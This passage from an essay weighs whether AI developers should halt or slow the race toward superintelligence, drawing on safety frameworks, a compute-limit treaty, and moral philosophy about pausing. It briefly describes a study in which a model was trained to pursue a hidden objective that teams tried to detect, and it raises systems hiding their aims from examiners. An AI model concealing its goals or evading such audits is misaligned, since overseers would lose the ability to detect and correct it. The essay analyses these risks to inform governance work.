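Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the world, asks for something similar without predicting certain doom. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he writes that people who aren't worried cannot describe a method that demonstrably controls even current systems, let alone give "strong and clear scientific assurances" about superintelligent ones.

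Most technologies never had to meet this standard. People built steam engines before they had a science of heat, and doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They could do without theory because they could learn from failures. Russell thinks AI is different. He compares it to an aircraft that takes off with everyone on board and never lands, so "it has to work perfectly for ever", without a test flight. If he is right, developers can't rely on trial and error and have to understand advanced AI beforehand.

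The book's critics mostly attack this premise. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a species that invented contraception. In a review of the book, the philosopher Will MacAskill objected that AI developers can do much that evolution could not, such as test a model in situations designed to expose bad behavior and then change its training. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the argument depends on a sudden jump in ability, which the book does little to defend. If AI improves gradually, researchers can study failures in weaker systems and may not need a complete theory before building slightly stronger ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the hardest problems are likely to appear only when systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Both sides could accept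 that current understanding is poor and still disagree about how much understanding developers need.

Russell disagrees with the book on another point. He thinks a safe superintelligence is possible but that the companies are not following the "long, narrow, difficult" path to it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks but argues that researchers with limited resources should deal with more urgent harms first. This argument is about priorities, so someone who accepted it could still require a great deal of understanding before anyone built superintelligence.

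A requirement of "understanding" is hard to check without a specific test. One possible test is whether researchers can find an aim that other people have hidden in a model. In 2025 a group at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internal workings or training data, did not. Outside experts could run many such tests and publish the results, and a regulator could require success on harder cases as models improved. But even a perfect record would only cover aims that people knew how to plant. A system more capable than the examiners might have an aim that nobody had thought of, or hide its aim in a way the tests hadn't covered.

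### Consensus and consent

Regulators who cannot assess the science could ask whether scientists agree. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last at least until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Russell was among about 800 early signatories, and Scher and colleagues later counted tens of thousands. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not sign.

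A survey could show fairly easily that the consensus does not exist now. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023, in which 38 percent of researchers who responded thought there was at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from AI that could outperform people at every task. It would be harder to recognize a consensus if one formed, because someone would have to decide who counts as a relevant scientist and whether to include employees of the companies that want to go ahead. These employees know the systems best, but the physicists who reassured the public about the Brookhaven collider also knew their subject, and some of them had plainly not thought carefully about how much risk of destroying the Earth is acceptable.

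Expert consensus is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose that 95 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and the other five put it at 10 percent. Most people would call this a broad consensus that the project was safe, but a government that gave all 100 opinions equal weight would estimate the risk at half a percent, which is 500,000 times Russell's looser limit. The government might have good reasons to ignore the five, but it would need to know their arguments, which a count of opinions leaves out.

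Public buy-in is a separate requirement because the public might not want a superintelligent system even if scientists agreed that people could control it. Russell says nobody he asks can tell him how people would find purpose in a world where machines did everything. People may also object to a risk simply because nobody asked them. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The passengers decline. If one of them were bleeding to death, they might tell him to go ahead, and the same risk would become acceptable because the people facing it had agreed to it for a good reason.

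The requirement of "strong public buy-in" does not specify how many people must consent, which people, or how to measure their support. Eight billion people will never all agree, so requiring unanimous consent would block superintelligence forever, along with most other large projects. A majority vote would let some people risk the lives of others, though governments already do this when they license a power station or go to war. The hardest cases are the people who get no vote. Americans could approve a system that might kill everyone in Nigeria, and children and future generations would have no say. Polls and referendums can measure support, but they would be easiest to run in countries whose companies stand to profit. Leaving these questions open probably helped to attract signatures, but someone would have to settle them before the prohibition could end.

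Scher and colleagues, who work on governance at MIRI, have drafted a treaty for the prohibition itself. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. The treaty would limit the amount of arithmetic that developers use to train a model:

- Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring.
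- Smaller training runs would be free of both.

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing to train as the treaty's upper limit would allow. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers get more ability from the same computing. Because better methods have this effect, the treaty would also restrict some research.

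Inspectors could check much of this, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive chips that only a few companies can make. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones, and require anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in a monitored facility. Research would be harder to monitor, because a few people with a new idea need very little equipment, so the draft relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would give up some benefits of AI, could help authoritarian governments and might leak sensitive information. They do not expect countries to adopt it soon.

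The treaty's limits on computing are more definite than the condition for lifting them. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers solve the critical problems of alignment, which could take decades. The coalition could count chips throughout that time, but before lifting the limits it would have to judge whether researchers had solved those problems. That judgment would again require a test of understanding or a credible estimate of risk.

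In a letter that Tegmark described to Democracy Now! in July 2026, researchers from competing AI companies made a more limited request for "some brakes", so that they could slow down if they needed to. A government could build the means to track chips and stop training runs without first deciding when to use them.

### Adequate institutions

A safe design is not enough if the people who control it are careless or malicious. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in 2017 and published in 2022, lists six dimensions for judging a project to build general AI: trustworthy people in command, the ability to keep its discoveries to itself, strong security, a real commitment to the common good, staff who constantly look for ways their system could go wrong, and enough resources to finish the job. It describes several levels for each, from a token effort to an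 excellent one.

Several of these requirements are easier to check than an estimate of the probability of extinction. Hired testers can try to break into a lab's buildings and computers, and an auditor can find out whether the safety staff have the power to stop a launch. Commitment to the common good is harder to judge, since every company claims it. If a project keeps its research secret so that rivals cannot copy it, independent scientists cannot check it for mistakes, and the public has to trust the people in charge.

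Bengio, who has the opposite fear, wants institutions that prevent any single person, company or government from abusing a powerful AI. He says we would still lack these institutions even if someone discovered how to control such an AI. Yudkowsky's ideal project, with its secrets and trusted leaders, might be what Bengio wants to guard against. Bengio also notes that institutions could partly replace science. If every country could coordinate perfectly, humanity would not strictly need to solve alignment, because everyone could avoid experiments that might produce an uncontrollable system.

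The Brookhaven collider is an example of inadequate institutional oversight. Kent understood that the government had authorized it partly because of the first report by Busza and colleagues. When they revised the report and withdrew their reassuring remarks, he knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek new authorization or tell the press. In April 2003, its website still directed readers to the original version. Kent wanted people to agree on acceptable limits on risk before anyone proposed a risky experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Governments could apply both recommendations to AI without scientific advances.

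So far, AI companies do poorly when judged by criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 such criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most policies did not mention a senior executive responsible for risk.

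These scores measure companies' written policies, so they can understate or overstate how careful a company is. They also involve judgment, and their benchmark comes from industries with decades more practice. But a company that copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each criterion would score 54 percent. On governance alone it would score 75 percent, compared with a median of 20 percent. Since at least one company has already made each of these commitments, the others can't easily claim that making them is impossible.

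### What companies use instead

All 12 companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept. Most instead use capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger specified safeguards. For example, a company might promise stronger security once its model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. By contrast, the aviation and nuclear limits are risk thresholds, which state the highest acceptable probability of a given harm.

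Capability thresholds have a practical advantage because a company can test what a model does but cannot yet calculate the chance that it will cause a catastrophe. However, Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability is only a proxy for risk. A model that finds flaws in software is more dangerous if criminals can use it and hospitals are slow to fix their computers, even though its test scores stay the same.

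Many companies also judge a model by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to some baseline. They choose different baselines, such as an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose each new model adds 10 percent to the risk from the one before, and every company regards 10 percent as small. After eight models the risk has more than doubled, even though every model passed its company's test. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can build up this way and mention a stricter rule from European transport, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

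Outsiders find it hard to compare companies' thresholds or check whether a model has crossed them. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, give the example of cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's depends on whether a model would add severe expected harm. The version of Anthropic's policy that they examined, from February 2026, had no cyber threshold at all. They propose a common minimum that every company would have to meet, based on the yearly harm from each type of attack:

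expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm from each success.

Suppose criminals attempt one type of fraud a million times a year, 1 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000. The yearly harm is $100 million. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1.2 million and the success rate to 1.5 percent, the harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for who can use the model. If only vetted customers have access, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $8 million. If anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, it might add $160 million. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore need very different safeguards, and a threshold based on ability alone would not reflect that difference.

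An auditor could question each of these inputs, but many are still guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe their values as illustrations, and even the present cost of cybercrime is uncertain. They use $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

They also do not try to calculate the expected harm from losing control of an AI system. The closest they come is a threshold for models that automate AI research, which could make loss of control and several other dangers more likely. A company would measure the normal pace of AI progress and check whether a new model had broken the trend. This covers what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they are watching for, but it would detect an acceleration only after it had begun.

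## Whether a better world's standard binds this one

Suppose everyone agrees that a competent civilization would halt the AI race until it had a reliable science of alignment. Premise 3 makes that civilization's requirements a standard for us, but we can fall short of that standard without it following that any particular company should halt. Philosophers have debated the same problem for individuals, who also tend to behave worse than they could.

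### Professor Procrastinate

A graduate student asks a professor to comment on a paper before an important job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, he will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees and never writes them, he will get no offer. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would not get around to it. Should she agree?

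This version comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). Holly Smith published the original in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the case famous in 1986. Possibilists think the professor should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she should decline, because declining would actually turn out better than agreeing. Both sides accept that she could write the comments but wouldn't. They disagree about whether she should take her own future failure as given when she decides.

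Possibilism awkwardly implies that she ought to agree however terrible the consequences of her procrastination would be. Possibilists reply that she has an unconditional duty to agree and write the comments, and a conditional duty to decline if she isn't going to write them. They can also admit that a friend should advise her to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman imagined a case in which hundreds of lives depend on a child turning right, but the child always does the opposite of what he is told. We should not tell him to turn right, even though that is what he ought to do.

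Actualism seems to let people escape their duties by being unreliable. Jackson and Pargetter's answer, which *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes, was that the professor ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She can't do both, but her reason for saying no is that she wouldn't write, and that reason would disappear if she did say yes and write. So a professor who declines still fails to do something she ought to do. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) reports that, in their view, the options to compare depend on exactly which question someone is asking.

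Actualism can require restraint, as well as justify continuing to build AI in an imperfect world. Suppose the best outcome would be for a company to train a larger model and test it for six months, but the company would actually give in to commercial pressure and release it after two weeks, which would be the worst outcome. A possibilist would conclude that the company ought to train the model, since training it is part of the best plan. An actualist would conclude that the company ought not to train it, since the company would release it too early. A competent civilization might therefore safely build something that we should not, because it would complete the tests that we would cut short.

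The professor's case fits a race between companies less well. Her plan fails because of her own later choice, whereas one company's pause may fail because of its rivals' choices. Michael Zimmerman, a possibilist, says that what matters is what the agent can control. A company does not control its rivals, so even a possibilist can let it take their conduct as given. Humanity as a whole could pause if everyone chose to, so a possibilist can say that humanity ought to pause without saying what any single company ought to do. People who argue that "we" should stop often switch between meaning humanity and meaning a single company without noticing.

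Philosophers usually discuss the case as if there were a settled fact about what the professor would do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for people who think her future is still open. On that view, she might reasonably ask how likely she is to write the comments if she agrees. In an invented scoring, agreeing and writing them is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and agreeing but not writing them is worth 0. Agreeing is then better if she has more than a 60 percent chance of doing the work. A company unsure how its rivals would respond to a pause can reason similarly.

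### An example to copy or an adviser to consult

Gary Watson, another philosopher, described someone who loses a game of squash so humiliatingly that she wants to smash her opponent in the face with the racquet. A perfectly rational player would walk over and shake hands. If the real player walked over, she wouldn't be able to stop herself from hitting her opponent, so she should leave the court and calm down.

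Tubert (2016) explains in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* that Michael Smith used a version of this case to separate two ways of consulting an ideal version of yourself. You can treat the ideal person as an example and do what she would do, or you can treat her as an adviser and do what she would want you to do, given your faults. Only the adviser gives the squash player sensible instructions. The adviser can also account for reasons we have only because we fall short. For example, an ignorant person has a reason to look things up that an all-knowing version of her would not have.

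A competent civilization can likewise serve as an example or as an adviser, and the two can point to different policies. Its people, being honest, would need no inspectors, but they would presumably advise us to hire many. They might share their research freely because none of them would misuse it, but advise us to restrict access to ours.

If premise 3 means that we should do whatever a competent civilization would do, it is false in cases like these. It is much more plausible if it means that we should do what such a civilization would advise. But premise 1 describes what the civilization would require of itself, so we need a further argument about what it would advise before we can conclude what we should do. The civilization might also advise different listeners differently. It could tell a government to negotiate a halt, and tell a company with no power over its rivals to lobby for one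 and do something else in the meantime.

The verdict doesn't depend on any of this. The player who storms off has done the best thing available to her, but people can still criticize her for being a bad loser.

The adviser has to decide which of our faults to take as given. If she accepts all of them, a greedy company can cite its own greed as one of the circumstances. Tubert starts from Bernard Williams's example of a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it's gin. A good adviser would ignore that desire. Tubert's adviser takes into account what a person is capable of and any desires that don't rest on other desires, such as a craving for pickles, but she does not accept desires that depend on mistakes.

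Suppose a company's founder wants to be first to superintelligence because he believes his main rival is reckless. Tubert's adviser would check that belief and disregard the desire if the belief was false. But if he simply wanted to be first, she would have to accept the desire, as she accepts the craving for pickles. That may be reasonable in a theory of what gives a particular person a reason to act, but it is a poor way to decide what the founder may do to everybody else. A competent civilization with good motives would have no reason to indulge him.

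The adviser should also be suspicious of the word "can't". The squash player really is unable to control herself. A company that says it can't pause usually means that pausing would cost it customers, investors or its lead. Those costs may be good reasons to continue, but they are not inabilities. (Policy realists raise similar questions about political will.)

### The theory of second best

If we can't do everything a competent civilization would do, it doesn't follow that we should do as much of it as possible. In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that this sort of reasoning can fail.

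Hammerton and Patra's *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?* gives a simple example. A doctor prescribes one pill for a serious heart condition and a second to control the first pill's debilitating side effects. Ideally, the patient should take both. But if the pharmacy has run out of the second pill, taking only the first may be worse than taking neither, even though it follows more of the prescription.

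Suppose a country taxes imported butter and imported bread equally, though ideally it would tax neither. If it can't remove the butter tax, Lipsey and Lancaster's analysis of trade implies that it should replace the bread tax with a subsidy, because people who buy more bread also buy more butter, and the tax has made them buy too little butter. If the second import is instead margarine, which competes with butter and with the country's own products, the best tax on it is above zero but below the tax on butter. Abolishing the margarine tax would draw people even further away from butter. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens 2019) quotes the general result: when something prevents an economy from meeting one condition of the optimum, the other conditions are "in general, no longer desirable".

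The same thing can happen with two AI developers. Let x be how much one of them slows down and z how much the other does, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the value of the result is

x + z − 2(x − z)².

The first two terms reward caution, and the last one penalizes a gap between the developers, because a gap may put the less careful one ahead. The best result is 2, when both slow down completely. If the second developer refuses to slow down, z is 0 and the value is x − 2x². The first developer then gets −1 by slowing down completely and 0 by carrying on at full speed. Its best choice is to slow down by a quarter, which gives 1/8 and so is better than either copying the ideal or giving up on caution.

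Philosophers often exaggerate the theorem, as Hammerton and Patra complain. It does not show that partial progress toward an ideal is usually bad. Someone with a sprained ankle and dry eyes should still use eye drops if the pharmacy has no ointment for the ankle, because the two remedies work independently. Many precautions against AI also work independently. A company that protects its models from thieves reduces the danger whether or not its rivals do the same. The value of a pause depends much more on what rivals do, so a company can safely copy a competent civilization's security measures without assuming that it should also pause.

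Thresholds cause a different problem. Hammerton and Patra imagine a government that adds $1,000 to a retirement fund if the saver puts in at least $1,000. A saver who puts in $900 gets nothing from the government. Pessimists who believe in the logistic success curve think alignment works this way.

Often nobody knows how the conditions interact. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when governments can reach neither the best outcome nor the second best, they should generally meet the ideal's conditions one at a time. Lipsey disagreed in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), because the effect of any one change depends on its context. *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) had already recommended looking for piecemeal improvements in specific situations, using theory, evidence and "large doses of judgment". A company with no idea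 how its rivals would respond to a pause might pause under Ng's rule, while Lipsey would advise it to learn something about the rivals first.

The trouble may come from describing the ideal in terms of policies, though Wiens thinks it can also affect values. If a society can't achieve the ideal balance between freedom and equality, the ideal balance between freedom and security may no longer be the right aim. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that the best outcome we can reach may still be the one closest to the ideal, if we describe outcomes by what is valuable in itself and more of each good thing is always better. People want a pause because they hope it will make a catastrophe less likely, not because it is valuable in itself, so a company should find out whether its own pause would do that.

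### A race between two developers

All the figures in this example are invented. Two developers are racing to build superintelligence, and each is equally likely to get there first. The careful developer's system would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and its rival's a 20 percent risk. Whoever finishes first ends the race. If both keep going, the total risk is

(1/2 × 10%) + (1/2 × 20%) = 15%.

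If the careful developer pauses to work on safety, its own risk falls to 2 percent, but its chance of finishing first falls to 10 percent. The total risk is then

(1/10 × 2%) + (9/10 × 20%) = 18.2%.

The main argument for staying in the race is that a careful developer that drops out makes its own system much safer but the world more dangerous. Anthropic has used similar reasoning about its own plans.

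A pause might also slow everyone down, though. Employees at the rival company might demand one too, or a government might decide that the danger must be real if a leading company has given up so much money over it. Suppose a general slowdown would cut the total risk to 2 percent, and let q be the chance that the careful developer's pause causes one. Pausing is better if

2q + 18.2(1 − q) < 15,

which means that q must be more than 3.2/16.2, or about 20 percent. The careful developer can therefore expect its pause to fail to spread, and still be right to pause.

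The answer is sensitive to the inputs. Each row of the table changes only the inputs listed in it, and the last column shows how likely a general slowdown would have to be for pausing to be the better choice.

| Change to the example | Risk if both race | Risk if only the careful one pauses | Chance of a general slowdown needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 18.2% | About 20% |
| The rival's risk is 50% | 30% | 45.2% | About 35% |
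| A general slowdown cuts the total risk only to 10% | 15% | 18.2% | About 39% |
| The rival's risk is 12% | 11% | 11% | Any chance at all |
| The rival's risk falls to 16% when nobody is chasing it | 15% | 14.6% | None |
| The pause is short: the careful developer's risk falls to 6% and its chance of finishing first to 40% | 15% | 14.4% | None |
| Both developers' risk is really 15% | 15% | 13.7% | None |

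People who want the careful developer to keep racing need to believe that it is much safer than its rival, that it would soon lose its lead if it paused, and that its pause would probably not spread. Their opponents can win by refuting any one of these beliefs strongly enough.

A developer's advantage in safety may be smaller than it thinks. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety. He thought it was partly luck that Anthropic had not had an incident as severe as one at OpenAI. If two developers each put their own risk at 10 percent and the other's at 20 percent, both will calculate that pausing alone is a mistake, but their estimates can't both be right. If the true risk is 15 percent for each, as in the last row, either could have reduced the danger by pausing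 alone.

The race itself may be making both systems more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time to use AI systems of a given ability for safety research before stronger ones arrive. Much safety research also measures risk, which is far less useful to a company that can't hold back when the measured risk is high. A developer that has ruled out pausing should therefore be less confident that its own risk is only 10 percent.

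How soon a developer would lose its lead depends on how far ahead it is and how long it pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader with a six-month lead, which could pause alone for about 12 months before its follower overtook it. That figure depends largely on how fast the model assumes the follower catches up, but it shows why a short pause by a leader can be a better choice than a long one by a company level with its rival.

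The hardest thing to estimate is whether a pause would spread. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. A catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser alike, so if the rival's system is just as likely to cause one, a developer that holds back gives up the prize and faces the same danger. A worse catastrophe therefore gives it no more reason to stop. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control over AI if the alternative was falling behind a rival country.

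But the catastrophe cancels out only if holding back leaves its probability unchanged. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the danger increases as AI abilities move further ahead of safety, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm can pause alone and benefit from its rival's own wish to avoid disaster. When the firms are level, both pause if their abilities are not too far ahead of safety and race otherwise, which suggests that an early pause is more likely to spread. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise looks for conditions in which a government would pause purely out of self-interest, given a 15 percent risk from racing. Because the payoffs in both models are assumed, they show that a pause could spread among selfish rivals, but not how likely that is among the real companies.

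The example also assumes that the first system ends the danger. Suppose instead that a safe system built first by the careful developer stops the rival only half the time. The total risk is then 19.5 percent if both race and about 19.2 percent if the careful one pauses. Winning is worth much less if the rival can still finish, and the case for staying in the race almost always depends on an unstated plan for what the winner would do next.

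### "Someone worse will do it"

Some people would reject the whole calculation because they think a decent person refuses to do certain things, whatever others will do instead. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. On a simple comparison of outcomes, George should take the job. Williams thought this comparison left out the importance of whose actions they are.

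In the invented race, the careful developer's system accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points of risk. If the developer pauses alone, its share falls to 0.2 points and its rival's rises from 10 to 18. This is a great improvement to someone who thinks we are each mainly responsible for the harm we personally cause, but someone who cares only about the total will see 3.2 more points of risk, which for 8 billion people means 256 million more deaths on average. That is a lot of deaths to accept in order to avoid causing harm oneself, and many people who believe in strict moral rules would allow an exception to prevent far fewer.

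Defenders of a strict rule can point out that "someone worse will do it" would excuse too much. An arms dealer can say it about selling to a dictator, and a prison camp guard can say it about his job. It may be true, since a crueler guard might replace him. We don't usually accept this defense, partly because almost anyone could use it and partly because the person offering it is usually being paid. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, rejects both the argument that America must get to self-improving AI before China and each company's claim that only it would use the technology morally. He still grants that employees have real reasons to stay, such as access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

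The comparison with the camp guard isn't entirely fair, because the guard certainly harms people, while a careful developer might lower everyone's risk. A closer parallel might be a tired passenger who takes the wheel of a bus from a drunk driver. He puts the other passengers at some risk, but most of them would thank him. But the passenger replaces the drunk driver, whereas a company that joins an AI race adds a competitor without removing one, and the existing competitors may speed up in response.

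Another objection is that a rule against murder works because nearly everyone keeps it, whereas a company that refuses to race upholds a rule that nobody else follows. But people have sometimes established a rule by following it first. In 1761 British Quakers decided to expel members who traded in slaves, although the trade was legal and other merchants could easily take over their business. Quakers later helped organize the campaign that led Parliament to ban the trade in 1807. Their refusal was right even if it saved nobody at first, and it probably helped change other people's behavior. However, the ban came 46 years after the Quakers' decision, and an AI race might be over in a small fraction of that time.

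A rule can also be justified by its results. William Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, looks for principles that would be good for everyone in a similar position to adopt, and that would help people tell whether racing to build a dangerous technology first is the best path or "a hubristic self-delusion". "Race if you are more careful than your rivals" would be a bad rule by this standard, because every company that believed itself the most careful would follow it. A better rule might let a company race only if outsiders could check that it was safer, and if it had said in advance what would make it stop. The company should also publicly support a halt that bound every developer, including itself. If it is racing only because others would race anyway, it loses nothing it claims to want when a government stops them all.

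## Objections from policy realism, and the replies

Policy realists judge a proposal against alternatives that actual institutions could carry out. Few of them think AI development is going well, but they object that everything real looks bad next to an imaginary civilization, including the reforms people might choose, so the comparison gives little help in choosing among them.

### The "nirvana" approach

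In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that free markets invest too little in invention, partly because inventors can't easily pass their risks to people more willing to bear them. He concluded that the best allocation would need the government, or another body not run for profit, to pay for research. Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 that Arrow had condemned the market without seriously examining its replacement. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), which is sympathetic to Demsetz, compares this to a skating judge who watches one contestant and gives the prize to another he hasn't seen.

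Demsetz called comparing an existing arrangement with an ideal one the "nirvana" approach, and recommended comparing real arrangements with each other. He thought it tempted people to assume that the alternative would work, that improvements were free, and that people could be different. Mining companies leave some iron ore in the ground because digging it up would cost more than the ore is worth, and nobody calls mining inefficient because of this. Similarly, insurers refuse to cover some risks because insured people take less care. Arrow counted these gaps in coverage against the market. Demsetz replied that carelessness is a cost like any other, and that it could be removed only if people were different.

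A policy realist could object when someone says that a competent civilization would license every powerful AI model. The licensing agency in that civilization understands the models and ignores lobbyists. A real agency would have to hire its experts away from the companies it regulated, and might come to depend on those companies as the FAA depended on Boeing.

Oliver Williamson, another economist, turned the objection into a test in *The New Institutional Economics* (2000). He presumes that an existing arrangement is efficient unless somebody can describe a feasible alternative and put it into practice with an expected net gain, after counting the costs of the change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A licensing law would cut the risk to 12 percent if it worked, but raise it to 16 percent if it drove development to a less careful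 country. Before counting its costs, the law passes Williamson's test only if it has more than a one in four chance of working, and the costs raise that threshold.

Williamson's criterion is a fair test for anyone who wants the law, but a strange way to judge the race itself, because if nobody can think of a workable law, a race with a 15 percent chance of killing everyone counts as efficient. Williamson is right that "it is impossible to do better than one's best", but our best might still be terrible.

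Demsetz himself allowed an ideal as a yardstick for comparing practical alternatives, as long as people measured all of them against it (*Demsetz on Comparative Institutions*, 2015). Under the theory of second best, though, the alternative nearest the ideal isn't always the best. Demsetz also didn't always follow his own advice. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, points out that two years before giving it, in an article on property rights, Demsetz had analyzed a single institution while claiming to compare several. People who oppose AI regulation make this mistake in reverse if they list everything that could go wrong with a regulator and assume that competing companies will correct their own errors.

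### Standards that nobody will meet

In *Utopophobia* (2014), the philosopher David Estlund argues against dismissing a standard because people will never live up to it. He grants for the sake of argument that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do, but denies that this excuses people from what they merely won't do. An action doesn't become harder as it becomes less likely. Estlund is almost certain never to dance like a chicken while giving a lecture, for example, but he could easily do it.

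A standard that requires people to be less selfish could be correct even if selfishness is part of human nature and people say they can't bring themselves to behave better. Estlund (2020), in *Precis of Utopophobia*, imagines Bill, who dumps his garbage because he is too selfish to make himself take it to the curb. His selfishness doesn't excuse him. Nina and Kim make the same plea, and eventually the whole human race might, but each person's excuse is as bad as Bill's.

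AI companies have a better excuse than Bill, since what each of them should do depends partly on the others. Estlund has a case for this too, in which a patient will die unless one doctor, Slice, operates and another, Patch, stitches the wound. Surgery without stitches would make the death agonizing. Both doctors go golfing, and each would have gone whatever the other did. Slice was right not to cut, because nobody would have stitched the wound, and Patch had nothing to stitch. But most people feel that somebody has wronged the patient. Estlund concludes that a pair of people can be under a moral requirement that neither is under alone. Each must do his part if the other does, and it ought to be the case that both do. Similarly, two AI companies could each be right that pausing alone would be useless, and the public could still be right to complain about both.

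This argument can defend a standard without showing that people should try to meet it. Estlund is defending standards of justice, and he admits that the chance of success matters when people choose practical goals, since pursuing a hopeless standard can be wasteful or even disastrous. He could accept Williamson's test for any actual AI law and still hold that the law's poor prospects do not show that the standard behind it is wrong.

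Someone who wants to get from the standard to a policy needs to know which obstacles can be overcome. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if we could actually bring it about. They divide the obstacles into two kinds, as Silva (2019) explains in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, which include economic conditions, institutions, culture and other people's motives, only make it less likely, and people can overcome them with time. Some things that are impossible now can also become possible later. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't speak it fluently today, but could after a few years of lessons.

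A treaty between the United States and China to halt AI development faces mostly soft constraints. By contrast, nobody can now produce a reliable test for hidden aims in a superintelligent system, however willing they are, though research might eventually make one possible. Demanding the test by next month is therefore unrealistic in a different way from demanding the treaty.

A person's own motives don't limit what is feasible for that person. The American government can cite China's unwillingness to sign an AI treaty as a constraint, but not its own unwillingness. Feasibility also depends on who is acting. Silva notes that a group of volunteers with day jobs might need years to change American health care, whereas a senator can help by voting for a bill. So anyone who calls an AI treaty politically impossible should say for whom, since what is impossible for a blogger may only be difficult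 for a president.

Realists might reply that this makes too many things feasible. *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints* objects that if we ask only whether people would succeed if they tried, we ignore whatever stops them from trying. A treaty might work if both governments wanted it, but still be a poor thing to campaign for if neither ever will.

### Learning from mistakes

Other realists doubt that anyone, however competent, could know the right requirement in advance. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials can't rank every value and examine every option before making a policy. Instead, they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, try one, and adjust it when they see the results. Lindblom called this "muddling through" and thought it was usually the better method. People who disagree about values can often agree on the next step,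 as American liberals and conservatives did when both supported larger old-age pensions. A small step can also be reversed if it turns out badly.

The mathematician John von Neumann reached a similar conclusion about technology in 1955. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes him as writing that safety lies in day-to-day judgment and that "to ask in advance for a complete recipe would be unreasonable".

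In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky criticized the demand for trial without error, a rule against introducing anything new until it has been proved harmless. He thought such a rule would leave society less safe, because the same things often cause harm and prevent it. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it overall. Small failures also reveal dangers that nobody predicted. Wildavsky thought it made sense to prevent dangers that people understood well and knew how to address. Otherwise he preferred resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens.

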